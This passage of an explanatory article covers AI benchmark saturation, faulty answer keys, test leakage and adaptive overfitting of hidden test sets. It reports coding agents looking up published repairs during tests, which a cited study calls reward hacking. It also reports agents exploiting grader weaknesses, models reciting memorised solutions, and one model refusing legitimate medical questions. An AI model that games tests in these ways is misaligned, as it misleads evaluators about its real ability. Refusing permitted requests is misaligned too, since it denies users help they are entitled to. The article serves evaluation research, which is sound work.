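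Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age had one of the most consistent effects in a statistical model that included all the benchmarks' properties. The researchers suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for familiar tests, though they accept that their data can't establish the cause. A simpler explanation is that people wrote the older tests for weaker models.

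The number of items was the other consistent predictor of saturation. Larger sets were less saturated, partly because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the saturation index S for any given gap.

Akhtar and colleagues also report that benchmarks written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the crowdsourced sets were older on average and the comparison can't fully separate the effect of age from that of authorship. One of their examples of a durable expert-made test is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 94% on its original version.

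Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, and the researchers reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit from privacy. Even if none of those four had been saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public ones, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would give a p-value of about 0.11. Privacy also wouldn't be expected to prevent every kind of saturation, since it can keep a model from memorising the answers but not from learning the skill.

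### Faulty items

A model can also stop improving on a test because errors in the answer key or grader keep the highest realistic score below 100%. Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had documented problems, including incorrect answers, ambiguous wording and overlap with training data.

Suppose the key has the wrong answer for 50 of 1,000 items, so a model that answers every item correctly scores only 95%. If one model correctly answers 99% of the other 950 items and a second answers 97%, and both answer the 50 miskeyed items correctly, they score 94.1% and 92.2%. The second model makes three times as many real mistakes, but its apparent error rate is only about a third higher. A third model that scored 98% would have to match some of the key's wrong answers, which would be a reason to suspect that it had been exposed to the key.

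Near the maximum, a more careful model may score lower than a less careful one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks, with the earlier model o3 on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. Both had web access, and the agent scored 91.4% while o3 scored 95.4%. OpenAI examined the answers by hand and found cases in which the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the grading, such as questions where Wikipedia may be wrong. The card doesn't give the number of these cases, so they may explain only part of the four-point gap.

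Safety tests have the same problem. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before taking consequential actions in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were grading mistakes. A developer who trained the model further to remove those recorded failures could make it ask for confirmation too often.

Evaluators can find faulty items by reading the ones that the best models fail, and then repair or remove them. Akhtar and colleagues point to SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that some graders reject working code. Anthropic leaves the airline part of τ²-bench out of its results because the test's maintainers have not yet closed loopholes in its customer-service policies. Repairs change the highest achievable score, which is a good reason to treat the old and new versions as separate benchmarks, as Epoch AI does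 with FrontierMath.

If the items are sound and cover the skill properly, saturation may mean that models have mastered the skill, which Akhtar and colleagues regard as a success. The remaining failures can help confirm mastery. A few scattered failures are consistent with it, but if most of the failures involve one language or one kind of request, the models have a weakness that can't be seen in the high average.

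### Safety tests with near-perfect scores

AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a catalogue page with results for 81 models, lists the set of 100 blatantly harmful prompts as saturated. This probably reflects real progress, since models have become good at refusing blunt requests. But it is weak evidence of general safety, because a model that passes all 100 prompts could still fail on up to about 3% of similar ones, and people who want dangerous help can phrase their requests less openly.

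OpenAI's standard set for disallowed content had reached the same point by July 2025. ChatGPT agent scored a perfect 1.000 in six of its eight categories, and 0.996 and 0.988 in the other two. OpenAI announced that the set no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety and that it would soon stop publishing the results. Its replacement, the Production Benchmarks, consists of harder conversations with several turns. Three categories that appear in both sets show how much room for improvement the old scores had concealed:

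| Category | ChatGPT agent, standard set | ChatGPT agent, Production Benchmarks | o3, Production Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.779 |
| Non-violent illicit activity | 1.000 | 0.826 | 0.739 |
| Violent illicit activity | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.838 |

OpenAI judged the agent and o3 equal on the standard set, but the agent did better in all 11 categories of the new set, by an average of 7.7 points. Part of that lead may come from building the new set around older models' failures.

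The new set, the Production Benchmarks, also revealed declines. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks later, attributes the differences it discusses between GPT-5's reasoning model and o3 on the standard set to noise. On the new set, GPT-5's faster model was significantly better than GPT-4o at handling requests about illicit activity, but significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI reviewed the sexual-exploitation failures by hand and judged them to be of low severity, but planned improvements in both categories. Both cards report results on the old and new sets side by side, which makes the two series easier to relate.

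A nearly saturated safety test can still be useful because a sudden drop in score clearly shows that a model has got worse. Anthropic keeps its original sets of single harmful and harmless requests for this reason. During the training of Claude Opus 4.6, the harmless set revealed an unusually high refusal rate, which Anthropic traced to prompts containing images and corrected before release.

Anthropic also experimented with harder versions of both sets to detect smaller differences. It used AI to generate 70,000 harmful and 70,000 harmless prompts in English, whereas people had written the 6,000 originals by hand. Many of the harmful requests had a hidden intent, and many of the harmless ones included long justifications. The table gives English results for both versions, but only the original sets include requests about explosives.

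| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests, original | Safe replies, harder | Refusals of harmless requests, original | Refusals, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

Sonnet 4.5 refused the original harmless requests less often than Opus 4.6 did, but it refused the harder ones about 200 times as often. It tended to treat a detailed justification as a possible attempt to appear legitimate. In one example, a user who claimed to be a medical student described a hospital placement at length, then asked about common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 refused and Opus 4.6 answered. The original set had too few prompts of this kind, if any, to expose the fault.

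Disguising the harmful requests had much less effect, and all four models still replied safely more than 98% of the time. New items reduce saturation only if they test a weakness the models have.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger sets as one way to keep models distinguishable, but with a very large set, even differences that hardly matter can be statistically significant. Opus 4.5 scored 0.10 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the harder harmful requests, which was statistically significant, but Anthropic's researchers found no meaningful difference in safety when they read the replies. The margins of error may also be too narrow because the set contains several versions of the same prompts.

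### Tests of dangerous capability

Scores near the maximum weaken the case for safety on both dangerous-capability tests and safety tests. If a model can't do a task that any serious attack would require, a developer has good grounds for ruling that attack out, provided the model made a full attempt and had suitable tools. A high score removes those grounds, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because a real attack may require much more. On a safety test, a failure is direct evidence of a problem, while a perfect score only means that the test didn't find one.

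In February 2026, Anthropic described all its cybersecurity tests as saturated and warned that it could no longer use them to track progress. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the Cybench tasks when it had 30 attempts at each, and 66% of the CyberGym tasks at the first attempt, so the description fits Cybench better than CyberGym. By July, when it released Claude Opus 5, Anthropic considered CyberGym saturated in the strict sense that the best models scored at or near the maximum, and dropped it from the system card.

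The tests it used instead include ExploitBench, which gives models 41 real faults in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models earn credit for up to 16 steps, from triggering a crash to running any code they choose. Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for cyber tasks, produced 132 complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99, Opus 4.8 produced two, and Sonnet 5 produced none. The partial credit also helps distinguish the weaker models. Opus 4.8 completed an average of 5.56 steps and Sonnet 5 completed 4.18, a difference that would barely show in a simple pass rate.

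Anthropic's tests of AI research ability have lost their original purpose even where the scores have no upper limit. The company used to treat them as "rule-out" tests, on the reasoning that a model that failed them could not greatly accelerate AI research. Opus 5 now exceeds the highest human performance levels on all but two. These three tasks illustrate the position:

| Task | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Level equivalent to 40 hours of human work |
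|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 431 times faster | 449 times faster | 300 times faster |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90% |
| Forecasting from past data (error, lower is better) | 4.51 | 5.68 | below 5.3 |

The first task is still useful for ranking models, and Opus 5 set a new record on it. But both models have passed the level that once separated a reassuring result from a worrying one, so a higher score can't help Anthropic rule anything out. The company still publishes the results to compare them with those of earlier models, but no longer uses them to make decisions about risk.

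Those decisions now rest mostly on judgment. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees, and none believed the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future tools, though some thought it might with sufficiently powerful supporting software. For Opus 5, the most important evidence was the staff's experience of using the model, which did not seem to them close to replacing them. Anthropic also found no sign that AI had doubled the overall pace of its progress for a sustained period. This evidence is more relevant to the question that matters than results on a set of short tasks, but outsiders can't check most of it, and Anthropic publishes only some of its internal measures.

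In biology, Anthropic relied more on trials with people once its automated tests for the most serious risks were largely saturated. In one trial, experts wrote protocols for reconstructing a virus with help from Opus 4.6, and the protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but it lowered that threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts. The result was above both thresholds, so the change made no difference this time. The lower threshold makes it harder for a future model to trigger the warning, though, and the change would be more convincing if Anthropic had made it before models came close.

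Longer tasks can also reveal differences that short tests miss. Opus 5 matched or slightly exceeded Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's automated biology tests. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another, having spent much of its time checking its own work. Anthropic cites this as a reason to consider Mythos 5 the more capable model for dangerous biological work. The size of the difference is uncertain because there was only one run of Mythos 5 and two of Opus 5, at different effort settings.

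## What happens when test questions or answers leak to the model?

A high score may partly reflect leakage, meaning that test items, their answers or close copies reached the model before or during the test. Leakage is hard to avoid because language models are trained on huge amounts of web text, which can include test sets and the papers, forum posts and software projects that discuss them. A developer can train on a test by accident and never find out.

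### Routes to the model

The most obvious kind of leak is an exact copy of a test item in the training data. A model that has memorised the answer will pass that item regardless of its ability, but it gains little on the rest of the test. Paraphrases and translations can have a similar effect, and they can enter the training data through datasets made by rewording a benchmark's questions.

Practice on the same kind of task can raise a model's score even if the training data contains no test items. A model that has trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions will probably do better on any multiple-choice test, including one written after its training. Part of this gain is real skill, but comparing the model with one that has had less practice misleads readers who take the difference in scores for a difference in knowledge.

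Answers can also reach a model during the test, which cleaning the training data doesn't prevent. An agent with web access may find the published solution to its task, so its score depends partly on how well it searches and what the harness lets it access.

The direction of the error depends on what the test measures. Leaked prompts from a refusal test can make a model look safer than it is, while leaked answers to a test of hacking skill make it look more dangerous.

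### Why unequal leakage does more harm

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and Model A can answer 70% of them without having seen them before, while Model B can answer 75%. Then 200 questions of average difficulty leak, and any model that has memorised them gets them all right.

| Who has memorised the 200 questions | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
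| Both | 76% | 80% | 4 points |
| Only A | 76% | 75% | −1 point |

If both models have memorised the questions, both scores are too high and the gap between them is a little too small, but the better model still leads. If only the weaker model has memorised them, it comes out ahead. Adding more questions from the same source would not help, just as it would not help with a biased grader.

Leaks are especially likely to distort comparisons between successive versions of a model. A newer model's training data usually run to a later date, so they may contain more copies of an old test, and the resulting rise in scores can look like steady progress. Comparing one model with and without a mitigation is safer, because any leaked material in the original training data is common to both versions. This is no longer true if the mitigation is further training on data that include the test prompts.

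### Searching the training data

Developers commonly search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test, and remove the documents that match. This catches exact copies, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier studies that found it misses paraphrased items and data derived from a benchmark without repeating its wording.

More thorough checks compare meaning as well. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about five million possible pairs. It searched for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that meant the same thing. It left out the benchmarks' reference answers, so it could have missed a training task that contained an answer without its question. This kind of check is practical for a small, curated collection but much harder for the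 web-scale text on which models first train. Outsiders usually can't attempt it on that text because companies rarely publish it.

Some test makers add a canary, a unique string of characters, to their files so that developers can find and discard any document containing it. A model that can reproduce the canary was very probably trained on the test files. But the method relies on developers to filter for the canary and on everyone who copies the test to include it. Someone who pastes a single question into a forum post will probably leave it out.

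### Prompting for recall: the audit of SWE-bench Verified

A tester who can't see the training data can check for leaks by asking a model to recite the test. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. OpenAI had created the set in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and discard the defective ones. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the test.

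OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. At least 59.4% of the problems, or 82, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

- 49 had tests that demanded particular details of implementation and so rejected many correct repairs. In one, the tests look for a function named "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions.
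- 26 had tests for features that the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a maths library, but the tests check the repair of three.
- 7 had other flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3. But the 82 flawed problems still make up 16.4% of the set. A model that solved every other problem but couldn't guess what the flawed tests required would score about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time.

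Flaws like these make leaked information unusually useful, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce details that nobody could work out from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them need a setting called "edit_only" that the description doesn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the setting and the approximate software version that introduced it.

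OpenAI then had GPT-5 test what GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the original repair and the tests, and had 15 turns to try different prompts. One grading model judged how much specific information the tested model reproduced, and a second checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced original repairs or exact details of the problem descriptions for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the exact change and its line numbers. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

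The GPT-5.2 example shows why the second check matters. Its prompt included the hint that the software "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", which almost describes the repair. The best evidence that GPT-5.2 remembered the repair is that it also added a check for a missing password, which was in the original programmer's version but not in the hint.

Recall of this kind proves exposure but doesn't measure its effect on a score. A model may recite a repair it could have written anyway, and a model that recites nothing may still have learned from the leaked text. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it published examples rather than a count for each model, so nobody can subtract the effect of memory from the scores or tell which company's model gained most. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers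 to do the same.

### Answers found during the test

At the time, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same probing had found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. But SWE-Bench Pro also uses bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects, so an agent that hasn't memorized a fix may still be able to look it up.

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured how often agents retrieve existing repairs. The study comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool and a model called Composer 2.5. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which had passed. It judged that the model had found the repair on the public web in 57% of them and in the project's stored history in 9%. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the repair rather than worked it out.

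Jain then removed the history and blocked all web access except for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This drop of 14.1 percentage points resulted from both changes, though it is sometimes described as a 14% drop caused by the lack of internet access. It is much smaller than the amount of copying might suggest. If 63% of the model's successes came from retrieval, it had looked up the answers to about 55% of all the problems, so it could apparently solve around three quarters of those without help.

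The effect varied greatly between models. These results are for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, with each model at the highest effort setting listed:

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 appeared to improve on Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points in the standard harness, but the improvement was six points in the strict one. Composer 2.5 led GPT-5.5 in the standard harness but trailed it in the strict one. All the models had the same web access, so the unequal advantage came from how they used it.

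In one Multilingual task, the agent tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019 and couldn't, because the test machine had a newer version of the program that already contained the fix. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the solution.

The drops are only a rough measure of leakage, because the strict harness also blocks documentation that a programmer would normally read. They also depend on the prompt, since agents tried to retrieve answers more often when Jain told them to keep working without stopping. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later project history from their software, but Cursor was using older copies. Cursor has some interest in discrediting public benchmarks because it has its own private one, but the study also reflected badly on Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, which had the largest drop, 20.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro.

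BrowseComp tests how well agents find obscure information online, so it can't be run without web access. *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis*, a Context Studios blog post relaying Anthropic's findings, reports that answers to the test had spread through academic papers and public discussions of code. Opus 4.6 took its final answer from such material on 11 problems, and on nine of them an ordinary search had turned up a paper containing the answer. Agents can also score points without solving a task by exploiting a weakness in the grader.

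### A newly written twin

If a model relies on memorised items, its score should fall on a new test that is otherwise the same. Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used this idea in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) to check GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems published in 2021. They commissioned GSM1k, a matching set of 1,205 problems written by people without help from any language model, and kept it private.

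A twin test set is useful only if it is as difficult as the original. The writers saw examples from GSM8k and wrote problems that took a set number of steps to solve, so that the mix of solution lengths matched. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. They then dropped more problems until the numerical sizes of the answers matched too.

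Several checks suggested that GSM1k matches GSM8k well. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, which could not have included GSM8k, scored about the same on both.

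In tests between April and July 2024, models scored up to 8% lower on the twin than on the original. Phi and Mistral models did worse on it at almost every size and version, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker pattern. This consistency matters because one small drop could easily be chance. A score of 80% on 1,205 problems has a standard error of about 1.2 points, before adding the uncertainty in the original score.

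The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop in score. Their developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the new problems even if they had memorised old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

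To test whether leakage had caused the drops, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k's test questions, which is usually higher if the model has trained on that text. Models that assigned the questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral trained for maths, had one of the largest drops although it did not assign the questions an especially high probability. The Llemma models assigned them a very high probability but had almost no drop, even though their published training data contained a few of the items. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions can't be the whole explanation, and suggest that some developers trained on similar problems or chose versions of a model by their GSM8k scores.

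A twin therefore detects reliance on particular items, but it can miss leakage to a model strong enough to pass both tests. It also misses general practice on similar problems, which would raise both scores.

### Unequal practice

Developers had begun to include question-and-answer material in early training and to choose training data by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) set out to measure the effect of such practices in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish these practices from cheating and regard them as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

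The study covered 56 base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into chat assistants. The researchers separated models trained before November 2023 from later ones and fitted this formula to their scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computing used in training, c is the level at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing. That advantage was about 7 points on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and 19 on GSM8K.

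The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again. To prepare the models for MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K they used about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant.

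Two further experiments support the idea that practice caused the gap. In one, the researchers used only older models and let some versions practise. This produced a gap like the original, and the gap disappeared when all the versions had practised.

The other experiment changed the format of two tests, a set of school science questions called ARC (unrelated to ARC-AGI) and a test of common sense called HellaSwag. Testers normally score these by which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no advantage when scored this way. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, a large advantage appeared. When they scored MMLU by probable continuation instead, the newer models' advantage vanished. Since the questions had not changed, memorised answers are an unlikely cause, and the newer models were mainly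 better at the multiple-choice format.

Equal practice changed the rankings considerably. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one moved 21 places on GSM8K. Since November 2023, models had appeared to achieve more with the same amount of computing. After equal practice, that apparent gain was only a sixth as large by the researchers' measure.

This correction compares how good models become after the same training, so it helps a company that will train a model further before using it. A customer who will use a model as supplied should care about the uncorrected score. The correction also takes computing time and requires plenty of suitable practice data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that it may fail if one developer has trained on data that nobody else can obtain. It is even less suited to comparing mitigations, since giving two models the same safety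 training could remove the difference being tested.

Unless models get equal practice, readers depend on developers to describe their training data correctly. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first stated that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the original set of visual puzzles. It corrected this on 24 November 2025, saying that it had mixed the public training and test puzzles and trained on a reshuffled split of them. The card's first chart showed scores on the public test set, so some of those scores may have come from puzzles the model had trained on.

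Anthropic replaced the chart with the ARC Prize Foundation's results on a semi-private set, which Anthropic says it did not train on. This addresses the problem of test puzzles appearing in the training data, but not differences in how much practice models had. A rival that had trained only on the public training set would still have had fewer puzzles to learn from.

### Testing on items newer than the model

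A model can't have memorised something that happened after its training ended, so a tester can check for memorisation by comparing its scores on older and newer items. The dispute over EVMbench shows that this comparison is hard to make fairly. OpenAI and Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, released the benchmark in February 2026 to test whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. The original version had 120 flaws from 40 security audits, most of them public.

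OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, objected that the best models had probably been trained on many of the audits used in EVMbench. Most of the audits date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenZeppelin says the training data ends in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. EVMbench blocks web access during the test and includes a marker string, but neither measure removes what a model has already learned from the public reports. The dates make the objection reasonable, but OpenZeppelin did not test whether any model could recall a report.

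OpenZeppelin also examined the audits from after August 2025, which models were least likely to have seen, and concluded that four of the flaws listed as serious were not real. One supposedly lets an attacker withdraw money through an arithmetic error, but the programming language cancels any transaction in which that error occurs. If the company is right, an agent loses credit for correctly ignoring these four flaws. They could change a score by at most 3.3 points out of 100, which might still reorder models with similar scores.

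All four come from Tempo, a new blockchain for payments. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) confirms that several items came from Tempo's own security review, and Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* mentions custom tasks from unreleased contracts. Using unpublished material was a sensible defence against leakage, but these items had not been through a public audit contest. Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm appears to have answered the criticism publicly. OpenAI's page now gives the number of flaws as 117 without explaining the change.

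Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tried the comparison with newer items. They calculated that about 36 of the 40 audited projects predate August 2025, and assembled 22 real attacks that took place after mid-February 2026, around when the newest models in their study were released. In the original results, the best agent exploited 72.2% of a selected group of flaws. On the new attacks, five agents made a total of 110 attempts, and none succeeded.

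The new task was also harder, so that result is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks. The agents had no hints, and they had to gather information from a copy of the live blockchain, obtain the tokens they needed and finish with a profit. On detection, the best agent found 65% of the flaws in the new attacks, compared with a best result of 47.5% when Peng and colleagues ran the original test. If leakage were the only difference, the detection score should have been lower on the new attacks. The new flaws may have been easier to find, because each case contained only one and somebody had already exploited it. A score based on 22 cases also has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. To isolate the effect of leakage, a tester would need new audit findings of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones, with the same hints, tools and grading.

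## How can a hidden test set be overfitted through its scores alone?

Even if an evaluator keeps every item and answer secret, each reported score reveals a little about the answers. A developer who uses earlier scores to decide what to submit next can build that information into the next model, even without intending to cheat. Researchers call the resulting false gain adaptive overfitting.

### Models chosen in advance

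Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard guarantee. Suppose an evaluator scores one model on n randomly drawn items. By Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result about averages, the chance that the score differs from the model's true average by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). With k models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε can't exceed the sum of the k separate chances:

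P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for ε gives the margin of error for all k scores together:

ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

On 1,000 items, with a 5% risk, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 7.0 for 400 models and 9.4 for a million. It grows slowly because k, the number of models, appears only inside the logarithm. The guarantee holds if a developer tests twenty finished versions and reports the best, provided all twenty existed before the first score came back.

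### The step that fails

Hoeffding's inequality requires a model independent of the test items. A model built in response to earlier scores is not independent, because different items would have produced different scores and therefore a different model. For the argument to hold, the sum has to include every model the developer might have built, as well as the ones submitted.

That number can be enormous. Suppose a developer tests 400 versions, notes whether each scored above or below half, and builds a final model from those results. There are 2^400 possible patterns of results, and each could lead to a different final model. Replacing k = 400 with 2^400 raises the margin on 1,000 items from 7 points to 37. With k versions, the margin grows like √(k/n) instead of √(log(k)/n), because the logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k.

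This is an upper limit on the error, and a developer might never come near it, but Blum and Hardt showed that a simple attack can produce errors that grow at this rate.

### Voting without knowledge

Suppose a developer knows nothing about the subject of a secret test with 1,000 yes-or-no items. The developer submits 400 answer sheets filled in at random, then reverses any that score below 50%, changing every yes to no and every no to yes. The final submission answers each item with the majority vote of the 400 sheets.

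A random sheet gets 500 items right on average, with a standard deviation of √1000/2, or about 15.8 items. After the reversals, every sheet gets at least 500 right. The average distance from the mean in a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, so the sheets now get about 512.6 items right on average. A typical sheet's chance of being right on any one item is therefore about 0.5126.

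That advantage is tiny, but the vote adds up 400 of them. On a given item, the average number of correct votes is 205, with a standard deviation of √400/2, or 10. The majority is wrong only if the count falls below 200, about half a standard deviation under its average. If Φ(x) is the normal distribution function, the probability that a normal variable lies no more than x standard deviations above its mean, the general result is:

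expected test score ≈ Φ(0.8 × √(k/n))

With k = 400 and n = 1,000, this is Φ(0.505), or about 69%. The vote still scores 50% on new items, because how well a random sheet scores on the test items is unrelated to its answers on other items.

The table compares the vote with the best single sheet as the developer first wrote it. The original guarantee covers choosing the best sheet.

| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote | Either one on new items |
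|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 56% | 94% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the sheets that score below half. By the same calculation, it would give about 64% with 400 sheets. They prove that the gain is at least of order √(k/n), but don't give the constant. Their proof holds even if each reported score is wrong by up to 1/√n, or about three points on this test, so coarse rounding doesn't remove the problem.

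*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with a more ordinary analyst, in which the constant 0.8 also appears. The analyst has n records with d attributes, all pure noise. The analyst checks whether each attribute's average is positive or negative, then uses those signs to combine all the attributes into one model. The model's apparent strength is 0.8 × √(d/n), although its true strength is zero.

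A developer might naturally try hundreds of small changes to a safety filter, keep each one that raised the test score, and combine them in the final version. Unlike the random sheets, some of those changes may really help. But the test score will still exaggerate the benefit, because the developer also kept changes that raised the score only by luck.

### The reusable holdout

An evaluator could prevent this overfitting by drawing a fresh test set for every new model, but 400 models would then need 400 sets. Dwork and colleagues found that adding suitable random noise to each reported score can reduce the number of test items needed. For a fixed accuracy, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number needed to score k models then grows in proportion to √k, rather than k as with fresh sets.

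Noise helps by hiding the influence of individual items. If the evaluator swapped one item for another, every possible series of reported scores would remain almost as likely, so anything a developer builds from those scores can't depend much on any one item. This property, called differential privacy, came from work on protecting people in statistical databases. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) improved the bounds and extended them to more kinds of question.

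A developer who already has practice data can save more. In the method that Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, the developer may study a practice set freely but can reach the held-out set only through a program called Thresholdout. For each model, the program works as follows:

1. It calculates the model's average score on the practice set and on the held-out set.
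2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as one percentage point, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the practice score, which the developer already knew.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

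Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful prompts in the practice set. If it blocks 89.6% of those in the held-out set, the developer learns only that the practice figure was about right. If it blocks 82%, the developer gets a figure near 82% and uses one unit of the budget.

Thresholdout also defeats the voting attack if the threshold is large enough to allow for chance differences between the two sets. It then mostly returns the random sheets' scores on the practice items, so the developer reverses and combines the sheets to suit those items. The final vote might score 69% on the practice items but only 50% on the held-out items. Because that gap exceeds the threshold, Thresholdout returns a figure close to 50%.

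The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the model's true average until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few concern models that have overfitted the practice data. The evaluator must draw the held-out items independently from the population of interest, and the developer must have no other access to them. The practice set doesn't have to meet these conditions, because the proof allows the first guess to come from any source.

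But the proof needs far more data than most AI tests contain. For 400 questions, a budget of ten, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 64 million items. The method may work with far fewer, since proofs of this kind often use larger constants than necessary. Still, the theorem gives no guarantee for a test with 1,000 prompts.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is simpler and adds no noise. The evaluator chooses a step size and keeps track of the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than the step, the evaluator publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the best score. For example, if the best score is 70% and the step is two points, the evaluator reports 70% for a submission that scores 71.5% and 74% for one that scores 74.3%.

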